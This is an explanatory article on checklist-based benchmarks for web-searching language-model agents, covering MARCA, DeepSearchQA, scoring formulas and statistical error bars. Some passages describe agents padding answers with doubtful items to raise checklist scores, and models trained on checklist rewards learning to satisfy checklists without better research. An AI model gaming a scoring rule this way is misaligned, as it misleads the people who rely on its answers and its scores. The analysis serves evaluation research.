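# Checklist-based evaluation of web search by language models

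## What a checklist test of web search measures

Checklist-based evaluation tests how well a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) answers questions that need many facts from many web pages. Before the test, its makers list what a good answer to each question must contain, and sometimes what it must avoid. Many papers call this checklist a rubric. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the answer and marks each item as met or not met. For example, one question in *MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) asks for a report on the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes. Its checklist has 14 items, one of which requires the answer to name Adrien Brody as best actor in a drama.

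The systems under test are search agents: language models that can issue search queries and open web pages, in repeated steps, before they answer.

### How a search agent works

Without tools, a language model answers from what it retained of its training text. A search agent also has tools, which are programs it can call by writing a request in a fixed format. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) reduces these to a search tool, which takes a query and returns a ranked list of pages, and a fetch tool, which takes a page's web address and returns its text. Commercial versions are similar. OpenAI's documentation lists three actions for its web search tool: search, open a page, and find something in the page. Anthropic describes a loop in which the model decides when to search, receives the results, and may repeat this several times before its final response.

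A round goes like this. The model reads the question and writes a query. The search engine sends back a handful of results, each with a title, a link and a snippet, which is a few lines of text from the page. From these the model picks a page that looks promising and opens it, and the text of the page joins everything gathered so far. Then it chooses again: a new query, another page from the same list, or an answer. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, at step $t$ the model has the question and the history $H_{t-1}$, picks a tool $\tau_t$ with parameters $p_t$ (the words of a query, say), and gets back an observation $o_t$, which extends the history:

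$$H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(\tau_t, p_t, o_t)\}$$

Each choice depends on the history, so a poor first search can misdirect the whole run. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the first search by adding a new step at the start, keeping the search engine and the rest of the loop unchanged. In this step, a module split the question into its clues (9.6 on average), searched for each clue separately, ranked the results and gave the agent the top five documents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the agent, the share of correct answers rose from 83.1% to 90.5%.

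Agents also differ in how many searches they make. Chen, Ma and colleagues found in *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) that GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question, while the smaller open model Qwen3-32B made about one, despite instructions to use the search tool.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) print the complete log of one short run in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*. The question describes an unnamed 16th-century building that was destroyed three years after its completion by attackers from a country on the same continent, rebuilt within the century, and damaged again in the mid-17th century. The agent's first query, "Fort Santiago", matched five pages. The agent chose two of them and fetched one section of each. These sections covered the fort's founding in Manila in 1571, the raid that destroyed it in 1574, the stone fort of around 1590 and the earthquake of 1645. The agent compared the clues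 with these dates and correctly answered "Fort Santiago". It had evidently guessed the name from the clues before searching and used the web to confirm the guess.

### Finding, choosing and combining

According to Almeida and colleagues, a reliable answer depends on the abilities to search the web, select the relevant evidence, and synthesise a complete answer from it. An agent can have one of these abilities and lack another. Wang and colleagues show this by sorting logs of wrong answers according to what happened to the pages known to contain the right answer.

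Wang and colleagues call it a retrieval failure when no page containing the answer appears in the agent's search results. In one such run, the correct answer was Boston and the agent answered "Santiago". In a selection failure, a page containing the answer appears in the results, but the agent doesn't open it. In one run, the correct answer was the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid, and the search results included three of the four pages that contained it. The agent twice opened a page listing the world's largest mosques instead, and answered "Faisal Mosque". In a synthesis failure, the agent opens the right page but still gets the answer wrong. One agent fetched a section of a page that gave the answer, "Red", but replied "white".

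The log-based definition of selection covers only the decision to open a page. Choosing among sources also means deciding which to believe when they disagree, and a log of clicks does not record that. Combining information involves more in a long answer than in a short one, because the agent must match each prize to the right film and keep track of the first winner it found while it looks for the last.

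### One short answer or many items

BrowseComp, a widely used test from 2025, does not need a checklist because each of its 1,266 questions has one short answer, and a grader only has to compare the agent's answer with the reference. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) says that human "trainers" wrote the questions to be hard to solve but easy to verify. BrowseComp's makers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them. A typical question asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, owes part of his backstory to selfless ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a television show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. Thousands of characters are possible, but checking a proposed name takes little time.

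Single-answer questions are easy to grade and leave little room for dispute, but they also let the agent stop as soon as one candidate fits every clue. When a question asks for all the winners of an award, finding eleven names does not show whether there is a twelfth. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) uses the term "Comprehensiveness Gap" for what single-answer tests leave out, and lists what an agent must do to close it: collate a master list from scattered sources, sometimes hundreds, none of which is complete; recognise when two entries are the same thing under different names; and decide, without certainty, when to stop looking. Xu and colleagues add that people's real queries are often loosely worded and call for several pieces of information, whereas BrowseComp-style questions call for one hidden name.

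Marking a list item by item shows how much of it an agent found. If a tester grades the whole list as right or wrong, a report with 13 of 14 items gets the same zero as an empty page, and the scores don't show which of two failing agents did better. Item-by-item marking requires someone to establish beforehand everything that belongs on the list, and a mistake there distorts the score of every agent tested.

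The idea comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. In 2003 the question-answering track of TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, began to grade answers to questions like "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" by counting "nuggets". Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, defines a nugget as an atomic piece of information, meaning that a human assessor can decide whether or not a response contains it. Assessors marked nuggets as vital if a good response had to include them, and they matched nuggets to responses by meaning rather than wording. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) used a language model both to write the nuggets and to look for them in the answers. The model's scores ranked whole systems much as human assessors did, though agreement on single questions still needed to improve.

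### Counting right and wrong items

The simplest score is checklist accuracy, the share of checklist items that an answer satisfies. If an answer satisfies $C$ of $T$ items, its checklist accuracy is $C/T$.

For questions that ask for a list, the TREC track used a pair of measures that also take wrong answers into account. Let $S$ be the number of correct items that exist, $N$ the number of items in the answer, and $D$ the number of those that are correct and distinct. Recall is $D/S$, the share of the correct items that the answer contains. Precision is $D/N$, the share of the answer that is correct. An item that appears twice adds to $N$ but not to $D$, so duplicates lower precision. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two:

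$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2D}{N+S}$$

Suppose eight correct items exist and the checklist has one entry for each. One answer gives six of them plus two wrong ones. A second answer repeats the first and adds eight more wrong guesses.

| Answer | Checklist accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 2 wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 right, 10 wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

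Checklist accuracy does not change, because in this case it is the same as recall. A reader of the longer answer would have to discard ten of its sixteen entries without knowing which. A checklist can also include prohibitions, but these catch only the mistakes that its author anticipated. A test that scores only checklist accuracy therefore rewards hedging, which means adding doubtful answers to a list to make it more likely to include the right ones.

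Agents produce answers of this kind. *TaxoBench* (2026) asks them to find the research papers that experts cited on a topic. In its main test, the best agent, OpenAI's o3, reached 20.92% recall and an F1 of 24.41%. In a re-test with three newer agents, the highest recall was 25.14%, but no F1 exceeded 19.74%. The newer agents raised recall mainly by listing more papers. The re-test used a different topic description, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the higher recall and lower F1 are consistent with the arithmetic above.

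The tester decides how heavily to penalize a wrong item. The 2004 track made recall three times as important as precision for its open-ended questions, using the formula $10PR/(9P+R)$. Under that weighting, the hedged answer in the table would still score 0.68. True precision can't be calculated for running prose without the total number of concepts in the response, and Voorhees saw no effective way to enumerate them. The track used length instead, allowing 100 characters for each nugget matched and taking points off a response that ran longer. Pradeep and colleagues measure only recall.

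The TREC score for lists is the mean of the F1 scores of the individual questions, so a missed answer lowers the score more when the list is short. The lists had between 2 and 41 correct answers, so missing one could lower a question's recall by as much as half or as little as 1/41.

Macro-F1 compares a judge's verdicts with those of human graders. The tester treats the human verdicts as correct, computes F1 separately for the "met" and "not met" classes, and averages the two scores. Plain agreement can make a careless judge look accurate. If humans mark 90 of 100 items as met and a judge marks all 100 as met, the judge agrees with the humans 90% of the time. But its F1 is 0.95 on the "met" class and zero on the "not met" class, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

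### Why the item is missing

All these measures assess only the finished answer. A missing item gets the same score whether the agent never found the page, found it but distrusted it, or read it and left the fact out, even though these problems need different fixes.

Separating them takes a more controlled test. Chen and colleagues built one from 830 BrowseComp questions. Instead of the live web, which changes from day to day, every system searches the same frozen corpus of 100,195 documents. Human annotators verified which documents support each answer, which lets the test measure evidence recall, the share of those documents that an agent's searches returned. With BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered 14.58% of the questions correctly and had an evidence recall of 16.42%. A stronger search engine raised its accuracy to 35.42%. When Chen and colleagues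 gave it all the supporting documents, which is called oracle retrieval, it answered 93.49% correctly. Its errors with search therefore came mostly from not finding the evidence, rather than from being unable to use it. Oracle retrieval somewhat overstates the model's ability, though, because it also removes the misleading pages that the model would otherwise have to rule out.

Other agents find the evidence but fail to use it. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the average share of answer-bearing documents that each agent's searches returned was 4.6 to 14.0 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Hamidi Rad and colleagues traced the 79 questions that GPT-5.5 still got wrong after their improved first move. In only 3 cases, no search returned a document with the answer. In 44, a search returned one but the agent never looked at even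 a preview of it. In 9, the agent saw a preview and went no further, and in 23 it opened or cited the document but still answered wrongly.

Wang and colleagues, using the same questions with a much weaker agent, found that retrieval failed on 42.7 to 46.5% of all questions, depending on the search method. This differs from the GPT-5.5 result partly because the two experiments define retrieval failure differently. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each search returned at most five results, and the agent saw all of them. In the GPT-5.5 experiment, a document could count as found even if it was further down a list than the agent ever paged. If only documents the agent saw counted as found, 47 of the 79 errors would be retrieval failures. Even a full log is not enough to determine whether the agent in the other 23 cases disbelieved the page, misread it or lost track of it.

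A met item is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues found that models tend to write parts of their final reports from internal knowledge, without a source. An agent that remembers who won best actor can therefore satisfy the checklist item without finding anything on the web.

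## MARCA: 52 list questions in English and Portuguese

MARCA, the test that the Golden Globes question comes from, has 52 questions, each in English and Portuguese. The name is short for "MAritaca Research Checklist evAluation". Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that trains the Sabiá language models for Portuguese, published it in April 2026 with Jusbrasil, a Brazilian legal information company. Almeida and colleagues ran 14 models on it, including some of Maritaca's own.

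### The questions and their checklists

The authors wrote the questions and checked the checklists by hand. The questions cover nine subject areas, and each asks about several entities at once, such as all the winners at a ceremony. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) calls this breadth-first search, because the agent has many things to look up in parallel. The report, which used MARCA before its release, also describes CLIMB, a companion test for depth-first search. In CLIMB, the agent must solve one sub-question to learn what the next one is, so an early mistake will usually spoil the final answer. On a MARCA question, an agent that can't find one winner can still get credit for finding the others.

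On the Golden Globes checklist, an answer that mentions Adrien Brody but gives him the wrong award fails the item about him. Each of the 14 items is worth about 7 of the question's 100 points. Since the question is one of 52, failing one item lowers a model's overall score for the run by about 0.14 points.

Checklists for questions about the present go out of date, so MARCA includes dynamic checklists. Each item specifies what the answer must state, and the test fetches the correct value at grading time. For example, if a question asks who heads each ministry of a government, an agent that correctly reports last week's reshuffle would lose points under an ordinary checklist written in the spring. With a dynamic checklist, the judge compares the answer with the current list of ministers.

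Dynamic items also test searching more directly, because a model can't have learned last week's appointment in training. But the fetched value is only as reliable as its source, and the tester has to grade soon after the agent answers, or a correct answer can become wrong in between. Two models tested six months apart also face different correct answers, which may not be equally easy to find.

### Searching alone and through subagents

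Almeida and colleagues tested every model in two settings. In the Basic setting, the model has the usual search and page-fetching tools. It can make up to 40 rounds of tool calls, and everything it finds goes into a single history. This is manageable if one page lists all the winners, but harder when each entity needs its own search. At one call per round, 40 rounds allow one search and one page for each of 20 entities, with none left for retries. By the end, the model has to find the facts about the first entity in a history that contains 20 pages and 20 lists of search results.

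In the Orchestrator setting, a lead model splits up the question and delegates the parts to subagents, which search the web and report back. The lead model has no direct access to the web, so it relies on what the subagents send it to write the final answer.

Delegation can help with list questions. A subagent looking up one award has less material to keep track of, and the lead agent reads a few reports instead of dozens of pages, so a gap in the list should be easier to notice. But the lead can't check a report against its source page, so if a subagent misreads a date or drops a name, the lead will probably repeat the mistake. And if the lead omits a condition from the original question when it delegates, the subagent can't apply it.

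### From verdicts to a score

The judge is GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on each checklist item.

Nogueira, in *Scaling LLM training at Maritaca AI*, explains why the company prefers checklist marking to asking a judge which of two whole answers is better. Long answers tend to be strong in some places and weak in others, and even a judge who knows the subject has trouble weighing these to pick a winner. Comparing every pair of answers takes $N(N-1)/2$ judgements for $N$ answers, which is 91 for 14 models on a single question, whereas checklist marking takes 14. The difference matters for MARCA because the full experiment produces 8,736 answers (52 questions, 14 models, two settings, two languages and three runs).

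If an answer to question $q$ in run $r$ satisfies $C_{q,r}$ of the $T_q$ items on the checklist, the score for the run is the average checklist accuracy over the questions, and the reported score $A$ is the average over the three runs:

$$A_r = \frac{1}{52}\sum_{q=1}^{52}\frac{C_{q,r}}{T_q}, \qquad A = \frac{A_1+A_2+A_3}{3}$$

The error bar that Almeida and colleagues print beside each score is the standard deviation of $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$.

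### What the error bar leaves out

Suppose a model scores 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 in its three runs. Its reported score is 0.81, with an error bar of 0.01. The error bar measures how much the score varies when the same model answers the same 52 questions again, not how much it would vary with 52 other questions of the same kind. A model that gave identical answers in every run would have an error bar of zero, even if the 52 questions happened to be the ones it was best at.

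*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between reruns, from data noise, the variation from using a limited sample of questions. The paper argues that people must account for data noise on most tests, because they care about the underlying ability rather than the particular questions. MARCA's error bars include only prediction noise.

The mathematics makes the omission plain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Let $x_i$ be the score that a model would average on question $i$ over endless reruns, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its score on that question from one run to the next. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the overall score is

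$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ reflects that some questions are harder than others. All three MARCA runs use the same questions, so this term doesn't contribute to differences between runs. The standard deviation across runs therefore reflects only the $\sigma_i^2$ part, and three runs are too few to estimate it well. If run scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to about six times it.

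The run-level bars give no way to work out the missing part, so its size has to be an assumption. If a model's scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{52}} \approx 0.042$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 8 points, so the true score of the model with 0.81 could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. The assumed standard deviation of 0.3 is reasonable for such a model but may overstate the uncertainty for the best ones, because scores between 0 and 1 with an average of $m$ can't have a standard deviation much above $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. That limit is 0.39 for an average of 0.81 and 0.30 for an average of 0.897, the highest score in the April results.

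More runs would not solve the problem. In an example from Miller, each answer is either right or wrong, and the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Running each question three times instead of once reduces the variance by four ninths, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. With 52 questions, the standard error would fall from 0.069 with one run to 0.052 with three, and would never go below 0.040. Halving that minimum would take 208 questions.

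Even these figures may be optimistic. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula, based on the central limit theorem, tends to give error bars that are much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case, if a model gets a perfect score on all 52 questions, its scores don't vary and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still get another question wrong. MARCA's questions were also chosen by its creators rather than drawn at random, and no formula for random samples can account for that choice.

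Scores for single subject areas would be much less certain still. The 52 questions are split among nine areas, about six each, so with the same assumed spread the standard error for one area is about 0.12.

### Comparing scores on the same questions

A comparison between two scores can be more precise than either score alone suggests if both come from the same questions. For example, a model might score 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 on three questions in English, and 0.85, 0.50 and 0.25 on the same questions in Portuguese. The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.30 in each language, but the differences between the languages are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. A hard question is hard in both languages, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of difficulty.

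Miller therefore recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. This is the paired method. Equivalently, if $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across questions,

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

For 52 questions and a standard deviation of 0.3 on both sides, the formula gives these values:

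| Correlation across questions | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed to exclude zero at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 0.059 | 11.5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 8.2 points |
| 0.8 | 0.026 | 5.2 points |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 3.6 points |

MARCA suits this method very well because every Portuguese question has an English version. One model's scores in the two languages are probably more correlated than the scores of two unrelated models, but calculating the correlation requires scores on individual questions, and the overall averages and run-level bars are not enough.

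The English and Portuguese versions of the 52 questions do not count as 104 independent questions. Miller illustrates the problem with MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that repeats each problem in several languages. Treating all its questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem together gave 1.62.

### What delegation changed

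Checklist accuracy in the April results ranged from 0.260 to 0.897. Most models did better in Orchestrator than in Basic, and the authors think that delegation helps particularly when a model struggles to combine many entities in a single context. Some strong models did just as well without it. The English scores of three models show both outcomes:

| Model | Basic | Orchestrator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
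| Sabiá-4 | 0.743 | 0.832 | +8.9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.640 | 0.719 | +7.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.815 | 0.779 | −3.6 points |

On a 14-item checklist, Sabiá-4's gain equals about 1.25 items, and GPT-4.1's loss about half an item. If the correlation between settings is 0.8, both gains are too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but if it is 0.5, only Sabiá-4's is. GPT-4.1's loss falls just inside the 95% interval even at a correlation of 0.9, so these results don't establish that delegation harms its performance.

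The ranking of the models also depends on the setting. GPT-4.1 beats Sabiá-4 by 7.2 points in Basic, where the model works alone, but trails it by 5.3 in Orchestrator, where it does not.

The reason delegation helps is less clear. Subagents can give a model more searches in total and a better way to organise them, and either could raise the score. A fairer comparison would allow both settings the same number of searches or the same amount of text.

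### The gap between English and Portuguese

Averaged over the 14 models, the English and Portuguese scores differ by only one to two points in either setting. The gap varies far more among individual models, from about 10 points lower in Portuguese to about 5 points higher.

These gaps seem to depend on whether the model works alone or delegates. Gemini-3-flash loses 9.5 points in Portuguese when it works alone and 1.1 when it delegates, while Qwen-3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, loses points only in Orchestrator. Almeida and colleagues chart the language gap only for Orchestrator, so their chart makes Gemini-3-flash look almost equally good in both languages. They note that Qwen-3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Pro lose more than 5 points in Portuguese, and that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Sabiazinho-4 (Maritaca's smaller model) score slightly higher in Portuguese than in English.

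Some of this variation is probably noise. Fourteen models in two settings give 28 gaps, and even if language made no difference to any model, a test at the 5% level would flag 1.4 of them on average. Gemini-3-flash's gap of 9.5 points would be significant at a correlation of 0.5 or more, but it is among the most extreme of the 28, and extreme results tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) handles such cases with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests several sets of scores on the same questions together. With only two sets, this method gives the same result as Miller's paired test.

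The small average gap also needs careful interpretation because all 14 models answered the same 52 questions. A few awkward Portuguese translations could lower most of their scores at once, and averaging over more models would not remove that error.

Almeida and colleagues suggest that some models may translate a Portuguese question into English before searching. They argue that this can work well when English pages cover the subject but fails when the answer is mainly in Portuguese sources, as with positions in the Brazilian government or details of the Copa Libertadores, South America's main football club competition. Their discussion includes no count of the languages the agents searched in.

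The suggestion does not fully explain the gap. Both versions of a question ask for the same facts, so a model that always searches in English should miss the same Brazilian facts in both and score about the same. English-only searching would explain low scores on Brazilian subjects, and perhaps why many models have almost no gap. For a model to score lower in Portuguese, something must change with the language of the question. For example, the agent might write worse queries in Portuguese, or get Portuguese pages about a subject that English pages cover better.

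Query logs could help distinguish between these explanations. A tester would record the language of every search and compare the two versions of each question, grouping questions about Brazil separately from the rest. In Orchestrator, the tester would also need the instructions the lead model gives its subagents, because it can receive a question in Portuguese and still write those instructions in English. This might be why Gemini-3-flash's gap nearly disappears in that setting, but the published scores can't confirm it.

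### What the searches cost

Almeida and colleagues measure cost by the total number of tokens used per question. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge for text. In the English Orchestrator results, the models that use the fewest tokens generally satisfy a limited share of the checklist, and those scoring near 0.90 use many more. But models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how many tokens they use.

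Long searches are expensive because, in a plain loop, the model reads its whole history again at every step. If each tool result adds $r$ tokens, then over $T$ steps the model reads

$$r\,(0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (T-1)) = \frac{r\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens of tool results. At 2,000 tokens per result, 40 steps come to 1.56 million tokens. Laitz and colleagues list GPT-4.1's price as $2 per million input tokens, so this reading alone would cost about $3.12 for one question. Four subagents that take ten steps each make the same number of tool calls but read only 360,000 tokens, for $0.72, plus whatever the lead model reads. Delegation can therefore lower the cost of each search, though the saving disappears if the subagents search much more. Providers often charge less for text that a model has read before, and Laitz and colleagues leave such discounts out of their costs.

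A model's price per token is a poor guide to what it costs to run. *Sabiá-4*, Maritaca AI's launch announcement for the model of that name, gives the cost in Brazilian reais of running four agent tests in Portuguese. Two are MARCA and CLIMB, and the others have the model buy football tickets and carry out everyday banking tasks. The table lists those costs with the combined scores on the four tests and the output prices from Laitz and colleagues.

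| Model | Combined score | Cost of the four tests | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 67.8 | R$27 | $0.92 |
| Sabiá-4 | 72.2 | R$36 | $3.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.5 | R$39 | $0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | R$102 | $8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, low reasoning | 90.4 | R$179 | $12 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 81.1 | R$181 | $14 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, high reasoning | 90.1 | R$225 | $12 |
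| Kimi-K2-thinking | 77.3 | R$305 | $4 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 85.7 | R$467 | $14 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 costs about a ninth as much per output token as Sabiá-4, yet its tests cost slightly more in total. Kimi-K2-thinking's token price is half that of GPT-4.1, but it cost three times as much to run. Part of the difference comes from reasoning tokens, which a model produces while it works towards an answer. GPT-5.2 cost more than two and a half times as much with high reasoning as without it, and scored 4.6 points higher. Gemini-3-Pro cost a quarter more at the higher setting, but its score didn't improve. The announcement doesn't give separate costs for MARCA, where the balance between cost and score may be different.

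### Scores of newer models

Maritaca AI's *Sabiá 4 Thinking*, a company post from June 2026 or later, reports MARCA scores for four newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 93.2%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 91.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.8%, and Maritaca's Sabiá 4 Thinking 83.9%. The other companies' models ran at medium reasoning effort, and GPT-4.1 was still the judge.

A model that scores 93.2% misses about one item on a 14-item checklist. The 1.7-point lead over Opus 4.8 is probably too small to establish with 52 questions. The gaps of 6.7 to 9.3 points between these two models and the other two are harder to attribute to chance.

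The post doesn't specify the language or the setting, so its scores can't show how much models have improved since April. Sabiá 4 Thinking's 83.9% is almost the same as Sabiá-4's English score in Orchestrator and 9.6 points above its English score in Basic. The new model could therefore be much better or barely better, depending on which comparison is right. MARCA still separates the four models better than the other two agent tests in the post, where no model scored below 96.7%.

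### Errors that the checklist doesn't catch

MARCA scores only checklist accuracy, so it rewards adding uncertain names to an answer, except where a checklist item forbids the wrong ones. This could explain some of the benefit of delegation, since several subagents will tend to return more names than one agent would, and the lead agent can usually include them all without losing points.

The results also don't show how many items a model could have supplied from memory, since both settings give it access to the web. Running the same questions without search tools would give a baseline to subtract. This is especially important for events such as the 82nd Golden Globes, held in January 2025, which many newer models will have seen in training. CLIMB starts each question from an event of 2024 or 2025 to try to force a search, but that protection weakens with every new generation of models.

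GPT-4.1 gives every verdict, and Almeida and colleagues report no comparison between its verdicts and those of human graders. GPT-4.1 is also one of the models tested, so it grades its own answers, and language models can be biased towards text like their own. Small grading errors matter more as scores approach the maximum. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of the items that an answer satisfies, a very good model loses almost 3 points, which would be over two fifths of what GPT-5.4 appears to miss. A judge that is slightly stricter with Portuguese text than with English would also create a gap between the languages' scores that is unrelated to searching. A few hundred human verdicts, half of them on Portuguese answers, would help to detect either problem.

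Maritaca also has a commercial interest in the results. According to Nogueira, the company builds a benchmark for every capability it wants to improve before it changes the training. He also says that in most of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own answers), the reward comes from a judge that marks answers against a checklist. A model trained this way could learn to satisfy checklists in general, for instance by writing longer lists, without getting better at research. Laitz and colleagues don't mention such training for Sabiá-4, whose last training stage they describe as preference alignment, and nothing in the published material indicates that any Sabiá model trained on MARCA's questions. The company's own figures don't favor its newest model, which came last of the four on MARCA.

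Almeida and colleagues have put the benchmark on GitHub, so other groups can rerun it with a different judge or without Maritaca's involvement. But the agents search the live web, which includes the repository. An agent that searches for the wording of a question could find the test itself, so anyone running MARCA now has to block the repository and any copies of it.

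## DeepSearchQA and WideSearch: counting wrong answers as well as missing ones

MARCA's scoring mostly ignores extra wrong names in an answer, but DeepSearchQA and WideSearch take points off for them. Google DeepMind and other Google teams published *DeepSearchQA* in January 2026. It has 900 prompts in 17 fields, including finance, health and history, and each prompt asks for either a single answer or a complete set. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses the reference answer as a checklist and marks each expected item as found or missing. It also lists every answer in the response that isn't in the reference.

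### One prompt, step by step

In one *DeepSearchQA* prompt, a user who needs small countries for a vaccination study asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. The agent must use World Bank data for 2023 and leave out any country with no immunization figure for that year.

A sensible agent starts with population, because that filter reduces about 200 countries to a small group. It then looks up life expectancy for each remaining country and drops those below 75. Finally, it looks up the immunization rates, drops the countries below 85% and those with no figure, and lists the rest.

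The reasoning is easy, but an agent can make mistakes in many ways. A country may have just under 2 million people one year and just over the next, so figures from 2022 can produce a different list. A search result may give a life expectancy from another organisation. If the immunization figure is blank, an agent that uses one from an earlier year may add a country that the prompt excludes.

The three filters give the same result in any order, but in some prompts the order matters. In one, a user who is moving house wants cities with an average house price below £200,000, then the five English ones with the most green space, then the three of those with the highest employment, and finally only those without a clean air zone. An agent that first removes the cities with clean air zones lets different cities into the top five. One wrong house price at the start can also change every later step.

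To check the reference answers, three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the writer's answer. Google's team compared the results and settled any disagreement by correcting the reference, rejecting the reviewer's answer or dropping the prompt as ambiguous. All the prompts refer to a fixed date or to data that shouldn't change, so they don't need MARCA's dynamic checklists, but the web pages behind an answer can still change or disappear.

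### Collating, merging and stopping

The vaccination prompt mainly tests collating, because the agent has to build the list from three sets of figures. Merging duplicates matters more when the sources use different names for the same country, such as "Czechia" and "the Czech Republic".

The prompts in *DeepSearchQA* vary in how hard it is to know when to stop searching. One asks which US states had a road fatality rate below 1 per 100 million vehicle miles in at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2005. An agent can check 300 figures, one per state for each of the six years, and know that it has finished. There is no such clear stopping point in a search for every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine begun in 2024, an example Google's team uses to illustrate real research needs.

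Most of the sample prompts name the source to use, such as Eurostat or Statistics Canada. Naming the source makes the answer checkable, but the agent then also knows where to look and often where the list ends. The test may therefore be a weaker measure than intended of whether the agent can decide when to stop searching.

### Four outcomes

Each prompt gets its own precision, recall and F1, and the overall score is the average F1. *DeepSearchQA* also sorts every response into one of four classes. Suppose the correct answer is the four countries A, B, C and D:

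| Response | Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Fully correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, D, E | Correct with extraneous answers | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| A, B, C | Partially correct | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| A, B, C, E | Partially correct | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E, F | Fully incorrect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Prompts with a single answer are graded more strictly. An agent that answers "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup fails, although its F1 score would be 0.67.

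Google's team treat "correct with extraneous answers" as the hedging class, but its size is only a rough guide to how much agents hedge. One of their examples is an agent that includes Pluto in a list of the planets, which could just as well be a confident mistake. An agent that hedges but still misses an item, as in the fourth row of the table, counts as partially correct instead.

F1 doesn't remove the incentive to hedge, either. Suppose an answer has $N$ items, $D$ of them correct, and $S$ correct items exist. The agent has one more candidate, with probability $p$ of being correct. Adding it raises the expected F1 if

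$$\frac{2(D+p)}{N+S+1} > \frac{2D}{N+S}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > \frac{D}{N+S} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

An agent whose list has an F1 of 0.8 raises its expected score by adding any candidate with more than a 40% chance of being right. At an F1 of 0.4, the chance only has to exceed 20%. Under checklist accuracy, any chance above zero is enough. If only fully correct answers count and the rest of the list is right, the chance has to exceed 50%.

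### The first results

Kaggle, Google's data science platform, ran ten systems for *DeepSearchQA*. The table shows results for seven of them, in percent. The "partially correct" column is 100 minus the sum of the other three classes.

| System | Fully correct | With extraneous answers | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
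| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 | 5.9 | 22.9 | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 |

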